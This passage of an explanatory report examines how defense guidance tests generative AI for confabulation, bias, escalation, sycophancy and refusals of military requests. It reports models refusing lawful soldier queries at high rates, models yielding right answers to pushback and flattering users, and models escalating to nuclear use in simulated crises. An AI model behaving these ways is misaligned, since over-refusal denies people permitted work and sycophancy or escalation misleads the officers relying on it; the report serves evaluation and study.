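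Asking a model about things that don't exist has clear uses in defense testing. Military work is full of rare names, such as unit designations, part numbers and minor bridges, and a commercial model can't have learned the secret ones unless they leaked. A tester could make up 300 plausible regulation numbers, ask what each one requires, and count how often the assistant describes a rule. The questions would contain nothing classified, so allies could share them more easily than real operational data. The tester should mix in real but obscure regulations, because otherwise an assistant that denied the existence of every regulation would get a perfect score. The tester also has to check that none of the invented numbers belongs to a real document.

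Long answers are harder to score. NIST warns that confabulation is a particular concern with open-ended requests for long responses and in fields that require expertise or knowledge of the context. Much of a headquarters' work fits this description. A two-page assessment can contain forty claims, and a model can decline to make one by writing, for example, that the reports do not cover the eastern road. A tester who marks each claim as right or wrong would give that sentence no credit, although it may be the most useful one in the assessment.

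A commander would learn more from tests on military tasks than from any civilian benchmark. Neither CDAO nor Google appears to have published how often GenAI.mil's models make errors or decline to guess.

### Which guidance would separate the two models

The measures in the guidance vary in how well they would distinguish the cautious model from the guessing one.

| Guidance | Relevant measure | Would it show the difference? |
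|---|---|---|
| American test manual | Accuracy, precision and recall | Accuracy would not; precision could |
| CDAO's toolkit | Calibration | Only if the guessing model overstates its confidence |
| JSP 936 | Performance targets; measures of uncertainty | It depends on the targets |
| NIST's profile | Checks of sources and citations | Only for answers that cite something |

Under the Department of Defense definition of accuracy, a declined question is not a correct prediction, so it lowers the score as much as a wrong answer. A tester might instead exclude declined questions from the calculation, which would raise the cautious model's accuracy to 94% (800 of 850). The definition does not specify which method to use, so two test agencies could report 80% and 94% for the same model.

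Precision is more useful. If a tester treats every answer given as a positive result, precision is 94% for the cautious model and 80% for the guessing one. Recall, counted over all the questions, is 80% for both. Together, these two well-known classification metrics reveal guessing. A program would itself have to adapt them to questions and answers, because the manual does not cover generative AI.

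CDAO's optional calibration gate can miss the difference, because the guessing model would be perfectly calibrated if it attached 80% confidence to every answer. This is less serious if the officer sees the 80% figure, which is a fair warning, but many products show only the answer. A team that uses the gate should therefore check what the user sees as well as what the model reports to the tester.

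JSP 936 requires teams to set performance targets, and the result depends on how they write them. Both models would pass a target of 80% right answers, but only the cautious one would pass a target of no more than 5% wrong answers. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends, but does not require, that models provide "measures of uncertainty" that their users can understand (paragraph 167). Neither JSP 936 nor the American manual calls for measuring how often a model declines to answer.

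Two other British recommendations are relevant to why models guess. If a team's analysis finds that data may be sparse or missing, the team should provide requirements and guidance for dealing with the gap (paragraph 146). One such requirement could be that a language model report when it has no information on a rare subject. The performance measures that developers use to optimize a design should also be justified and documented (paragraph 152). A British team could cite that paragraph when asking a vendor whether training gave any credit for "I don't know". If the vendor won't answer, the team can still ask the model about 300 invented regulations and count how often it guesses.

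## What "bias" means in each guidance document

"Bias" has at least six meanings in defense testing, and each compares the model with something different, so testers rarely know in advance which answers count as biased. By contrast, a tester who asks a model about 300 invented regulations already knows that any description of one is false.

| Meaning | Definition | Measure | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
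| Statistical error | Errors that fall mostly in one direction | Average estimate minus the true value | An assistant keeps underestimating fuel needs |
| Unbalanced data | Data with too many or too few cases of some kind | Each kind's share of the data against its share in operations | Few training images show launchers in snow |
| Unequal treatment of groups | Worse outcomes or more errors for one group | Gap in selection rates or error rates | A tool writes weaker promotion summaries for women |
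| Human cognitive bias | A predictable error in people's judgment | Share of wrong outputs that users accept | An analyst trusts a false summary because software wrote it |
| Political slant | A lean toward one side of a political dispute | Change in the answers when the sides swap | A briefing presents one party's view of a treaty as fact |
| Lean toward a course of action | A preference for one kind of decision | Share of cases in which the model recommends it | A planning assistant usually recommends a strike |

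A model can tend toward unequal treatment, political slant or favoring action, and unbalanced data may cause any of these tendencies. Cognitive bias occurs in the people who build or use the system.

### Bias as an engineering term

In statistics, bias is the average error of an estimate, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. Suppose a battalion will need 100 tons of fuel, and a planner asks each of two assistants for an estimate five times.

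| | Estimates (tons) | Average | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady assistant | 88, 90, 91, 89, 92 | 90 | −10 | 2 | 102 |
| Erratic assistant | 70, 130, 85, 115, 100 | 100 | 0 | 450 | 450 |

Variance measures how far the estimates scatter around their own average, and the mean squared error equals bias² + variance. The erratic assistant has no bias in this sense, but its estimates are less useful. A planner who knew about the steady assistant's bias could correct for it by adding ten tons to each estimate.

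The Department of Defense probably meant bias in the statistical sense when it listed "bias, variance, and instability" among the things testers may track in a model (paragraph 3.2.b.(2)(b)). Bias and variance are usually paired in statistics, and the preceding paragraph warns that the same training inputs can produce different models on different runs. This reading isn't certain, because the list also includes safety and security, and the manual's glossary doesn't define bias. A test agency could report an average error or a gap between groups, or it could leave bias out, since the item is optional.

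(The UK Ministry of Defence also uses the word in a purely technical sense in paragraph 60, where "weights and biases" are numbers that a neural network learns. Those biases have nothing to do with fairness.)

Unbalanced data gets more attention in the British text. Under paragraph 157, teams should show that their data is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. "Complete" data takes account of real-world distributions. "Balanced" data may need extra examples of things that are rare in the real world, so that the model learns to recognize them. These two aims can conflict, so correcting one kind of bias can replace it with another.

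Suppose 5% of aerial images show a missile launcher, but a developer trains a classifier on a set in which half do. The classifier is given an image with features four times as common in launcher images as in others. At the training set's proportions, the chance of a launcher is 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%. At the real proportions, it is (0.05 × 4) / (0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1) = 17%. A classifier that reports 80% has learned to recognize a rare object but overestimates how often it appears. The developer can correct for this afterward, but only if someone remembers that the training set was deliberately unrepresentative.

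The American manual's rules on representative test data cover many of the same issues without calling them bias. NATO's 2024 strategy does use the word, stating in paragraph 13 that AI systems require quality data "which does not include unintended bias". No large collection of human writing could meet that standard, which is stricter than NATO's 2021 principle of only minimizing such bias.

### Unequal treatment of groups

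Most of the guidance uses "bias" mainly to mean unequal treatment of groups. In 2021, NATO committed to taking "proactive steps" against unintended bias in the development and use of AI and in datasets, and said these efforts would seek to minimize bias against individual traits "such as gender, ethnicity or personal attributes". The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles similarly define "equitable" as taking deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.

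In its test manual's glossary, the Department of Defense changed the 2020 definition of "equitable" to "AI capabilities that are fair and operate in an unbiased manner". The 2020 version describes what people must do, so a program could satisfy it by documenting its efforts. The new version is more demanding because it describes the result, but it is circular, since the manual defines neither "fair" nor "unbiased". Paragraph 4.1.a.(8) requires a test strategy to demonstrate alignment with the principle, so programs covered by the manual must demonstrate this without an explanation of what it means.

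JSP 936, from the UK Ministry of Defence, sets the most specific duty. It attributes discrimination mostly to skewed data or to designers' subconscious biases, and warns that it can cause harm even when a person makes the final decision (paragraph 66). Teams must analyze data, learning algorithms and models for "unwanted bias that may lead to unintentional harms" (paragraph 69). If harm may arise, they must develop ways to monitor and mitigate it (paragraph 70). They must also identify everyone the system affects, including civilians and the targets of military action (paragraph 52), so a team testing a surveillance tool has to consider the villagers it might misidentify as well as the soldiers who use it.

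NIST also counts differences in performance between languages and dialects as bias. For example, a model might summarize interviews accurately in standard Arabic but poorly in a rural dialect. NIST points out that users may wrongly assume the model works equally well for both groups and leave the dialect speakers worse off than if no AI were used.

Someone still has to choose a measure of bias, and the usual measures conflict. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women for a technical course, and 200 of the men and 100 of the women meet the standard. The tool recommends 80% of the qualified candidates and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group.

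| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified candidates recommended | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 0 points |
| Unqualified candidates recommended | 80 of 800 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 0 points |
| All candidates recommended | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 7 points |
| Recommended candidates who qualify | 160 of 240 (67%) | 80 of 170 (47%) | 20 points |

Statisticians call the gap in the third row the demographic parity difference. The larger of the gaps in the first two rows is the equalized odds difference. This tool scores perfectly on equalized odds but fails on demographic parity. When groups qualify at different rates, no imperfect tool of this kind can eliminate every gap at once. The difference in qualification rates may come from earlier unequal treatment, such as in who received technical postings.

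DecodingTrust, one of the tools in CDAO's toolkit, calculates both differences. It gives a language model short descriptions of people, asks it to predict whether each has a high income, and compares the predictions by sex. It also varies the balance of men and women in the prompt's examples, so a tester can see how unbalanced examples cause unequal treatment. A project leader who picks a fairness tool from the toolkit's list is therefore choosing a definition of bias, perhaps without noticing. CDAO's bias bounty relied on people to decide what counted as bias, and they often disagreed.

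NIST acknowledged in a footnote that calling a disparity harmful requires a baseline, and that people can reasonably disagree about which one to use. It therefore concentrated on examples in which someone ends up worse off than with no AI system. That baseline works for a personnel tool that replaces an existing board, since the Army can look up the board's past decisions. It is less helpful for a task that nobody did before.

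### Intentional bias and the people around the model

Some bias is deliberate. A mine detector should err toward false alarms, because missing a mine is worse than digging up a tin can. If a missed mine is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should sound whenever the chance of a mine exceeds 1 in 101. Most of its alarms may be false, and it will look badly biased to a tester who measures only average error.

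The UK Ministry of Defence is the only one of the four bodies to address deliberate bias directly. Paragraph 71 requires teams to consider the ethical harms of even an intentional bias and mitigate them "as appropriate". For the mine detector, a team might ask who is harmed by the false alarms, such as farmers who can't use their fields. NATO's principle covers only unintended bias, so a developer who deliberately built in the bias could argue that the principle doesn't apply.

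This matters for language models because vendors deliberately shape the models' behavior. Suppose a vendor trains an assistant to recommend caution in every medical question. A military hospital might welcome that for routine care but not for triage after an attack, when sending every doubtful case to a surgeon would delay treatment for the worst casualties. The British paragraph would apply here if the ministry's team knew about the vendor's choice. Otherwise, the team would have to find the tendency toward caution by testing.

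One way human cognitive bias enters a system is through its designers' assumptions. NATO warned of this in June 2022, citing flawed assumptions about the role of women in defense. Such assumptions could make a system less effective as well as unfair. For instance, a planning tool designed on the assumption that local women have no role in an insurgency would miss couriers who are women.

Users have biases too. NIST describes automation bias as excessive deference to automated systems and says it can worsen both confabulation and harmful bias in the model. A tester can measure deference by giving analysts 50 false summaries of equal quality, 25 labeled as a colleague's work and 25 as an AI system's. If the analysts accept 5 of the summaries labeled as a colleague's and 12 of those labeled as an AI system's, the difference comes from the label or, with numbers this small, from chance.

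British teams must analyze how people will help in "preventing AI bias" (paragraph 125c). Someone also has to test whether people can do this. A reviewer who sees one promotion summary at a time is unlikely to notice that the tool underrates women, because each summary may look reasonable on its own.

### Political slant and the 2025 neutrality order

President Trump's July 23, 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, gave bias a political meaning in federal purchasing. It directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The truth-seeking principle calls for models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The ideological neutrality principle calls for nonpartisan tools and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs, unless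 the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

Intent is hard to test. A tester who finds that a model favors one party can't tell from its answers whether the developer planned this or the model learned it from its training text. One reason to ask for the vendor's instructions to the model is that they may show whether the developer planned it.

The order also conflicts with some of the guidance on group treatment. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and includes in this the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in a model's outputs. NIST gives the underrepresentation of women and minorities in generated images of doctors and judges as an example of harmful bias. A vendor that adjusts a model to show more female judges could therefore address NIST's concern but breach the order. The conflict is narrower for a personnel tool,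 because the order also objects to discrimination by race or sex. A test that swaps only the candidate's sex should be acceptable under both.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued its guidance, memorandum M-26-04, on December 11, 2025. It told agencies to put the principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing procedures by March 11, 2026. Vendors are to provide documents such as an acceptable use policy and a model card, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. Neither the order nor the memorandum sets a benchmark, sample size or pass mark, so an agency can comply largely by collecting documents from vendors.

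The order covers executive and military departments, including the Pentagon, but it directed the budget office to make exceptions, as appropriate, for national security systems. In federal law, these include systems for intelligence, command of forces and weapons. They also include other systems critical to a military mission, except routine payroll, logistics or personnel applications. The neutrality terms therefore apply more clearly to an assistant that drafts leave policies than to one that advises on a crisis. Defense Secretary Hegseth's later demand for benchmarks of model objectivity could cover some of the exempted systems.

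A team can test a model for slant without an answer key. It could request 200 pairs of briefings, with each pair arguing for and against a disputed defense policy, and compare how the model handles each side. If the model refuses 3 of the briefings in favor (1.5%) and 31 of those against (15.5%), that 14-point gap is evidence of a slant even if every briefing it did write is accurate. The result might change with a different set of policies, so the team would have to choose them before seeing any answers.

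TrustLLM, another tool in CDAO's toolkit, instead has models choose between options on subjective matters, including ideology, and treats declining to choose as the neutral response. That standard is sensible for a question about which party is better, but it would be a poor one for a staff assistant, whose users often need recommendations.

### Models that lean toward escalation

An assistant that recommends blockading ports too readily could help start a war, even though such a recommendation is neither true nor false and may favor no party or demographic group. Researchers have measured this tendency by giving models crises to manage.

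The most systematic design is the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, which Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues published in 2025 with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It tests seven models on 400 scenarios about military escalation, intervention, international cooperation and alliances, and compares their recommendations between models and between the countries involved.

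Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven models also showed some preference by country, often recommending less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. This country comparison is a dispositional test because the tester changes the countries involved but keeps the situation much the same.

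The seven models date from 2024 and are well behind those now in service, so the ranking is of little use to a buyer today. The finding that models differ is more likely to still hold. It means a headquarters could change the advice it receives just by changing vendors.

Results from simulated crises are more dramatic. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) had models play eight countries over a series of turns, and all five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set three newer models against each other as leaders of nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games, and no model ever chose to surrender or accommodate its opponent.

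The 95% figure needs a comparison before it can count as evidence of bias, because a game about a nuclear crisis encourages nuclear moves and human players might use the weapons often too. The country comparison in the think tank's benchmark is easier to interpret, since a tester can see that the amount of escalation depends on the country without knowing what the right amount is.

Measuring a gap between countries takes many scenarios because both rates are uncertain. If a model recommends force in 60 of 100 scenarios when it advises one country and in 45 of 100 when it advises another, the 95% confidence interval for that 15-point gap runs from about 1 to 29 points.

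None of the guidance clearly classes such a result as bias.

| Guidance | Would a lean toward escalation count as bias? |
|---|---|
| American test manual | Unclear, because it doesn't define the word |
| CDAO's toolkit | Only if a project team records it as a concern |
| JSP 936 | Probably, if the lean is unwanted and could cause harm |
| NATO's principles | Possibly, though the examples are all personal traits |
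| NIST's profile | Partly, if the recommendations are too uniform |
| 2025 neutrality order | Only if the lean is ideological |

The UK Ministry of Defence guidance most plausibly covers an assistant's unintended tendency toward aggression. The harms in paragraph 68 include physical ones and aren't limited to discrimination, so the duty to analyze models for unwanted bias can include a tendency that gets people killed. The underlying principle refers to "unexpected or unintended biases or harms" (paragraph 49d), which is broad enough to include aggression that nobody intended, even though the paragraphs around paragraph 68 are about unfairness to groups.

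NIST pairs bias with homogenization, in which a model's outputs are too much alike, and warns that many users of one model can suffer the same failure together. If every brigade consults the same assistant and receives the same plan, an enemy with access to that assistant can predict the plan. A model with varied outputs could still lean toward escalation, for example by recommending a blockade one day and an air strike the next.

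### A tool that passes one bias test and fails another

Suppose a language model reads tips from the public in two towns and flags the ones that describe a real threat. Each town sends 1,000 tips, and 100 of them describe real threats. People in the southern town write in a dialect that the model handles poorly.

| | Northern town | Southern town | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 100 | 100 | 200 |
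| Messages flagged | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Real threats flagged | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| False alarms | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Real threats missed | 10% | 50% | 30% |

A tester who takes bias to mean statistical error would pass this model. It flags 200 messages and there are 200 real threats, so its overall estimate is correct. Comparing accuracy between the towns would not reveal a problem either, because there are as many false alarms in the north as missed threats in the south.

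The model is badly biased if bias means unequal treatment. It misses half the threats in the south, which leaves residents and patrols there exposed. In the north, soldiers may search 50 households for no reason, five times as many as in the south. A British team, which must analyze a model for unwanted bias, should find this if it breaks down errors by town. An American team could find it while demonstrating that the tool is equitable, but the manual that requires this demonstration excludes generative AI.

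Suppose the vendor fixes the dialect problem, and the model makes the same errors in both towns. The unit also asks the model what to do about each flagged message, and it recommends a raid in 90% of cases. Experienced officers who read the same messages would raid in 40% and watch the house in the rest. The model treats the towns equally and has no political slant, but it recommends more than twice as many raids as the officers would. To detect this, the tester has to record the model's recommendations as well as the messages it flags, and the unit has to decide beforehand how many raids are too many.

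## Sycophancy and the guidance on operator trust

A sycophantic assistant recommends a raid to an officer who wants one and surveillance to an officer who would rather wait. This differs from an assistant that recommends too many raids no matter who asks. The American operational test manual, Part 1 of JSP 936 and NIST's Generative AI Profile have no term for sycophantic behavior.

Two handbooks from 2026 don't seem to address sycophancy either. Chochtoulas and colleagues' guide for NATO commanders has a chapter on AI's limitations that covers hallucination, bias, opaque models and misuse by adversaries, but not deference to the user. Whittaker's summary of the British AI Practitioner's Handbook describes human-centered design and testing by business, technical and user groups, but doesn't mention sycophancy.

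Most of the relevant guidance covers how far operators should trust a system, how they learn its limits and whether they notice when it goes wrong.

### What the guidance asks of the operator

The UK Ministry of Defence wants users to "calibrate their trust", which means relying on a system as much as its performance in a given use deserves. It calls training "critical" for this and wants the training to include edge cases that "stress the human machine team" (paragraph 129). It says teams should identify alternative sources for an AI system's advice, which also help show the system's "level of influence" on decisions (paragraph 42), and should include that influence in the risk analysis (paragraph 43). Neither paragraph covers the operator's influence on the system, which is what sycophancy involves.

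| Text | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| JSP 936, 129 | Training that helps users calibrate their trust | "Critical" and "essential", but no "must" |
| JSP 936, 130 | The same need in the analysis of training needs | should |
| JSP 936, 42 and 43 | Alternative sources; the AI's influence on decisions | should |
| JSP 936, 131 | Assurance of teams in which people and AI learn from each other | must |
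| American manual, 3.3.a.(3)(f) | Users' ability to recognize and react to unexpected behavior | will |
| American manual, 4.1.a.(7) | A strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming | must |
| CDAO's toolkit | Overdependence on the system | Voluntary |
| NIST's profile | Human-AI configuration | Voluntary |

Paragraph 131 may be the most useful British text for addressing sycophancy. It applies where people and AI learn from each other's behavior during joint training, and it requires case-by-case assurance of each team's overall behavior. An assistant that remembers its user's preferences nearly fits that description. After six months with a colonel who dislikes caveats, it may have stopped offering them, and a test of a fresh copy would not reveal the change.

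The Department of Defense also wants testers to use "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments" of operators (paragraph 3.1.b.(4)), such as measures of workload or attention. These can show that an officer is overloaded. But an assistant that always agrees probably makes the work feel easier, so low strain isn't evidence that the assistant is good.

CDAO treated trust partly as something to build. Radha Plumb, who then led the office, said at the toolkit's launch that faster adoption requires leaders and warfighters to "trust AI-enabled tools". The toolkit is more cautious. It lists overdependence as a risk, along with "frozen moments", presumably when someone who relies on a tool hesitates to act without it. NIST's category of human-AI configuration covers automation bias, over-reliance and emotional entanglement, as well as the opposite problem, aversion to algorithms.

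Chochtoulas and colleagues want AI systems to explain their recommendations so that staff can challenge or override them. They also advise treating a language model's output as a draft to check against trusted sources. They cite research in which people with moderate knowledge of AI tended to trust it too much, so a short course could conceivably make officers more confident without improving their judgment.

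Much of this advice has little binding force in American programs. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined a hypothetical targeting program under the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway. It rated coverage of human oversight as partial because the extensive guidance on responsible AI does not carry over into mandatory planning documents or review gates.

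### The case for testing the team

A commander cares whether the tank crosses the right bridge, not whether the assistant kept its answer when an officer disagreed. If an assistant endorses 40% of officers' mistaken load limits, but officers look up the limit in an engineer's register 95% of the time, only 2% of the mistakes get past both (0.40 × 0.05). A ministry could reasonably spend its money on the register and on training people to use it.

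This approach also draws on decades of human-factors testing in cockpits and control rooms, where specialists have learned to measure errors, workload and the detection of faults. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) argues that tests must represent the human, since militaries usually expect a person to keep the combined system's behavior acceptable. But it also finds "significant gaps" in the ability to test human-machine teams reliably, despite centuries of research on human behavior. Methods for testing people who converse with equipment are less mature than the well-established methods for testing people who operate it.

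The 2% figure depends on officers checking just as often when the assistant agrees with them. If agreement reassures them and they check only 60% of the time, 16% of the mistakes get through (0.40 × 0.40), eight times as many. The assistant's tendency would then weaken the safeguard meant to make it harmless. Testers can't detect this effect by testing the model and the officers separately.

### What an officer learns by asking again

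An officer who doubts an answer will often just ask again: "Are you sure? I thought it was 60 tons." This is a sensible check with a colleague, but a sycophantic assistant may simply agree, which gives the officer little or no information.

How much the agreement is worth depends on how often the assistant agrees with officers who are right, compared with officers who are wrong. By Bayes' rule,

odds of being right after agreement = odds before × P(agrees | officer right) / P(agrees | officer wrong)

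Suppose the officer starts out with a 70% chance of being right.

| | Steady assistant | Yielding assistant | Fully sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the officer is right | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Agrees when the officer is wrong | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| Ratio | 19 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Chance that the officer is right, given agreement | 98% | 85% | 70% |

All three assistants might give the same reply in the same confident tone. An officer who mistakes the fully sycophantic assistant for the steady one will feel 98% sure but have only a 70% chance of being right. Asking a third time can make this worse, because the officer may count each agreement as new evidence.

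Sycophancy is a problem for calibrated trust. Training can teach an officer that an assistant is right nine times in ten, but that figure comes from neutrally worded questions. Once the officer has expressed a view, the assistant's reliability depends on whether that view is correct, which is what the officer wanted to find out. The American measure of whether users can predict a system's actions has a similar weakness, because users who correctly expect the assistant to always agree with them would score very well even when its answers are wrong.

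The British recommendation on alternative sources works much better against sycophancy. A printed bridge register gives everyone the same limit. But the source has to be independent of the assistant, not just outside the conversation. If the operations officer believes the limit is 60 tons and the logistics officer believes it is 40, each can ask the same assistant and come to the planning meeting with an answer that confirms their belief. A colleague's opinion is therefore not an alternative source if it came from the assistant.

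Training could help more if it taught officers to ask questions without revealing their own view, or to open a new conversation and claim that the limit is 30 tons instead of 60. If the assistant accepts both figures, its agreement on that point is worthless. This takes a minute and needs no technical skill, though a senior officer in a hurry is unlikely to do it for every fact.

### How researchers measure sycophancy

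Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) describes models that "single-mindedly" pursue human approval. Testers can't observe whether a model is doing this, so they measure how its answers change when the user's view changes.

A pushback test separated the two assistants with the same accuracy score. This test needs a control, because models sometimes change their answers even when no one objects. Suppose a model gives 300 right answers. It changes 12 of them (4%) when the tester only asks it to answer again, and 90 (30%) when the tester objects. The objection then accounts for about 26 of the 30 percentage points.

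A stated-view test includes the user's opinion in the initial question. The tester writes three versions of each question, in which the user gives no opinion, the right answer or a wrong answer. A model might score 85%, 93% and 61% respectively. Neither the rise to 93% nor the fall to 61% indicates a change in knowledge, since in both cases the model is partly repeating the user's answer. This test suits staff work, where officers often state their view when they ask a question.

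Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of challenge in *SycEval*. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions in mathematics and medicine, then contradicted the answers with increasingly strong rebuttals. The models changed their answers to fit the rebuttal in 58% of cases, from wrong to right in 44% and from right to wrong in 15% (figures are rounded). Rebuttals that cited a source caused the most changes from right to wrong. An officer who misremembers a regulation but quotes its number may therefore sway a model more than one who simply objects.

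The 58% figure overstates the problem because most of the changes it counts were corrections, which a defense tester would do better to report separately. The 15% figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model's first answer was wrong, so it understates how readily the models abandoned right answers. If they had been right at first in half the cases, they would have abandoned about 29% of their right answers. All three models are well behind those now in use, so the study's design is more useful to a ministry than its rates.

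Neither test detects flattery that contains no false statement, such as praise for a colonel's weak plan. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments on personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants, people who dealt with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

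That last result raises a problem for guidance built on operator trust. The participants were civilians with personal disputes, and officers with professional training may react differently. But if officers show even part of the effect, a test team that asks users whether they have confidence in an assistant will tend to reward sycophancy. Judging an assistant by "end-user acceptability", which Whittaker lists among the effects that British developers should consider, could do the same.

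Defense buyers wouldn't have to do all the measuring themselves. Georgetown Law also proposes that AI companies reduce the risk through audits, independent evaluation and public disclosures. A ministry could ask for the audit and evaluation results in a contract and rerun a sample of the tests with its own questions.

### Adapting a human-machine teaming test

The best existing test to adapt for sycophancy is the American evaluation of whether users recognize and react to unexpected behavior. Normally, a tester makes the system fail and watches whether the operator notices. To test for sycophancy, the tester should instead give the operator false information. Officers receive a written briefing before each planning problem, and some briefings contain a wrong fact, such as an outdated load limit. The officers then work on the problem with the system, and the tester records whether their final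 decision still relies on the wrong fact.

Three groups of officers would do this: one with no assistant, one with the assistant as sold, and one with a locked version that always repeats the answer it gave to a neutral question, whatever the officer types. The locked version shows what the model would contribute if the user could not sway it. The table uses invented numbers to show the share of final decisions that are wrong.

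| Briefing | No assistant | Locked answer | Assistant as sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a wrong fact | 50% | 15% | 40% |
| Entirely correct | 5% | 8% | 4% |

When the briefing is wrong, the assistant as sold corrects far fewer decisions than its knowledge would allow. When the briefing is correct, it does slightly better than the locked version, which leads some officers to abandon correct facts. The better choice therefore depends on how often officers start out wrong. If that happens in 10% of cases, the assistant as sold leads to 7.6% wrong decisions and the locked version to 8.7%. At 30%, the figures are 14.8% and 10.1%. The two versions lead to equally many wrong decisions when officers start out wrong in about 14% of cases. A program office could not work this out from the model's pushback rate alone or from the team's average success on ordinary missions alone.

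With 200 decisions in each cell, the 25-point gap in the top row would be clear, but the 4-point gap in the bottom row could easily be due to chance. Testers could also record how often officers open the bridge register after the assistant agrees with them and after it disagrees. Eye tracking, a physiological measure that the American manual would allow, could show whether the officers read the register.

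The trial misleads its participants, so testers would have to explain the deception afterward. British teams that run it as research must also follow the ministry's separate rules on human participants (paragraph 83). The trial takes hundreds of hours of officers' time, too much to repeat for every model update. Testers could limit repeat trials to cases where an automated pushback test shows a noticeable change or the assistant takes on a new kind of work.

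## Conflicts between a model's trained values and a military task

An assistant may refuse a lawful task that conflicts with its trained values. An officer who gets no useful answer often can't tell why, because vendors restrict military use of their models in three different ways.

| Limit | Where it sits | What the officer notices | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The usage policy that the customer accepts | Nothing, since the model still answers | Renegotiate |
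| Filter | Separate software that screens prompts or answers | A blank reply or a standard notice | Adjust it or switch it off |
| Trained value | The model itself | A refusal, a vague answer or a missing part | Retrain the model or choose another |

Only a trained value is a tendency of the model.

Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, has had all three kinds of limit, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values, and in the commercial version it adds software that can detect and sometimes block harmful use. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a monitor that scores prompts for risk but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon is purely contractual, and Anthropic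 has no technical means of enforcing it.

Customers can accidentally run into limits that don't suit their work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the agency to adapt the model to its mission. The court's account doesn't specify whether training or a filter caused the refusals, though a tester would need to know which one to fix.

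A tester can separate the filter's effect from the model's by running the same prompts with the filter on and then off. Suppose 90 of 300 lawful planning requests get no useful answer from the complete product, and 60 still get none with the filter off. The filter alone accounts for 30 failures and the model for 60. This test doesn't cover contract restrictions, so a model could pass it perfectly while its vendor kept the right to cancel the service over the same requests.

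### Refusal rates on military prompts

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models and 3 military ones. US Army veterans, led by one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 queries without AI help. They chose queries that soldiers would realistically and commonly ask but that current models were likely to refuse.

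Software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a second language model classified the reply as a refusal, a deflection (a generic answer or change of subject) or a case where the tested model lacked knowledge. The team counted blank replies separately because they probably came from filters. The table shows the results for some of the public models.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
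|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7% | 69.7% | 21.3% | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |

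Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the ranking is a poor guide for buyers. The two Grok rows are more useful because they show that turning on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, doubled the refusals. A team that tests one setting and deploys the other could get very different behavior.

The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes military models and would benefit if buyers thought general-purpose models refuse too much. However, they reported that one of their own military models refused 96.7% of the queries.

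The results depend heavily on who writes the prompts. The team had a language model write 1,047 more queries, which were less realistic. Command R+ refused 81% of the veterans' queries but only 28% of the generated ones, while Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off rose from 42% to 84%. Some of the generated queries were impossible to answer, such as one that asked for the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment without naming the carrier. Because the query lacked necessary information, a good assistant would ask which ship the user meant rather than refuse on safety grounds.

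*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of military questions, found far fewer refusals, with a highest rate of 1.7% among its 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini averaged 94.3% correct on the benchmark but refused 94.7% of the veterans' queries. Most of the difference in refusal rates probably comes from the choice of questions, since the veterans deliberately picked ones that models were likely to refuse. The results show that a model can answer military questions very accurately and still refuse many requests that soldiers consider legitimate, though neither refusal rate is the one a headquarters would see in daily work. The few refusals in *ARMOR 2025* tended to fall on high-consequence questions, such as when the rules of engagement authorize force or how to handle detainees.

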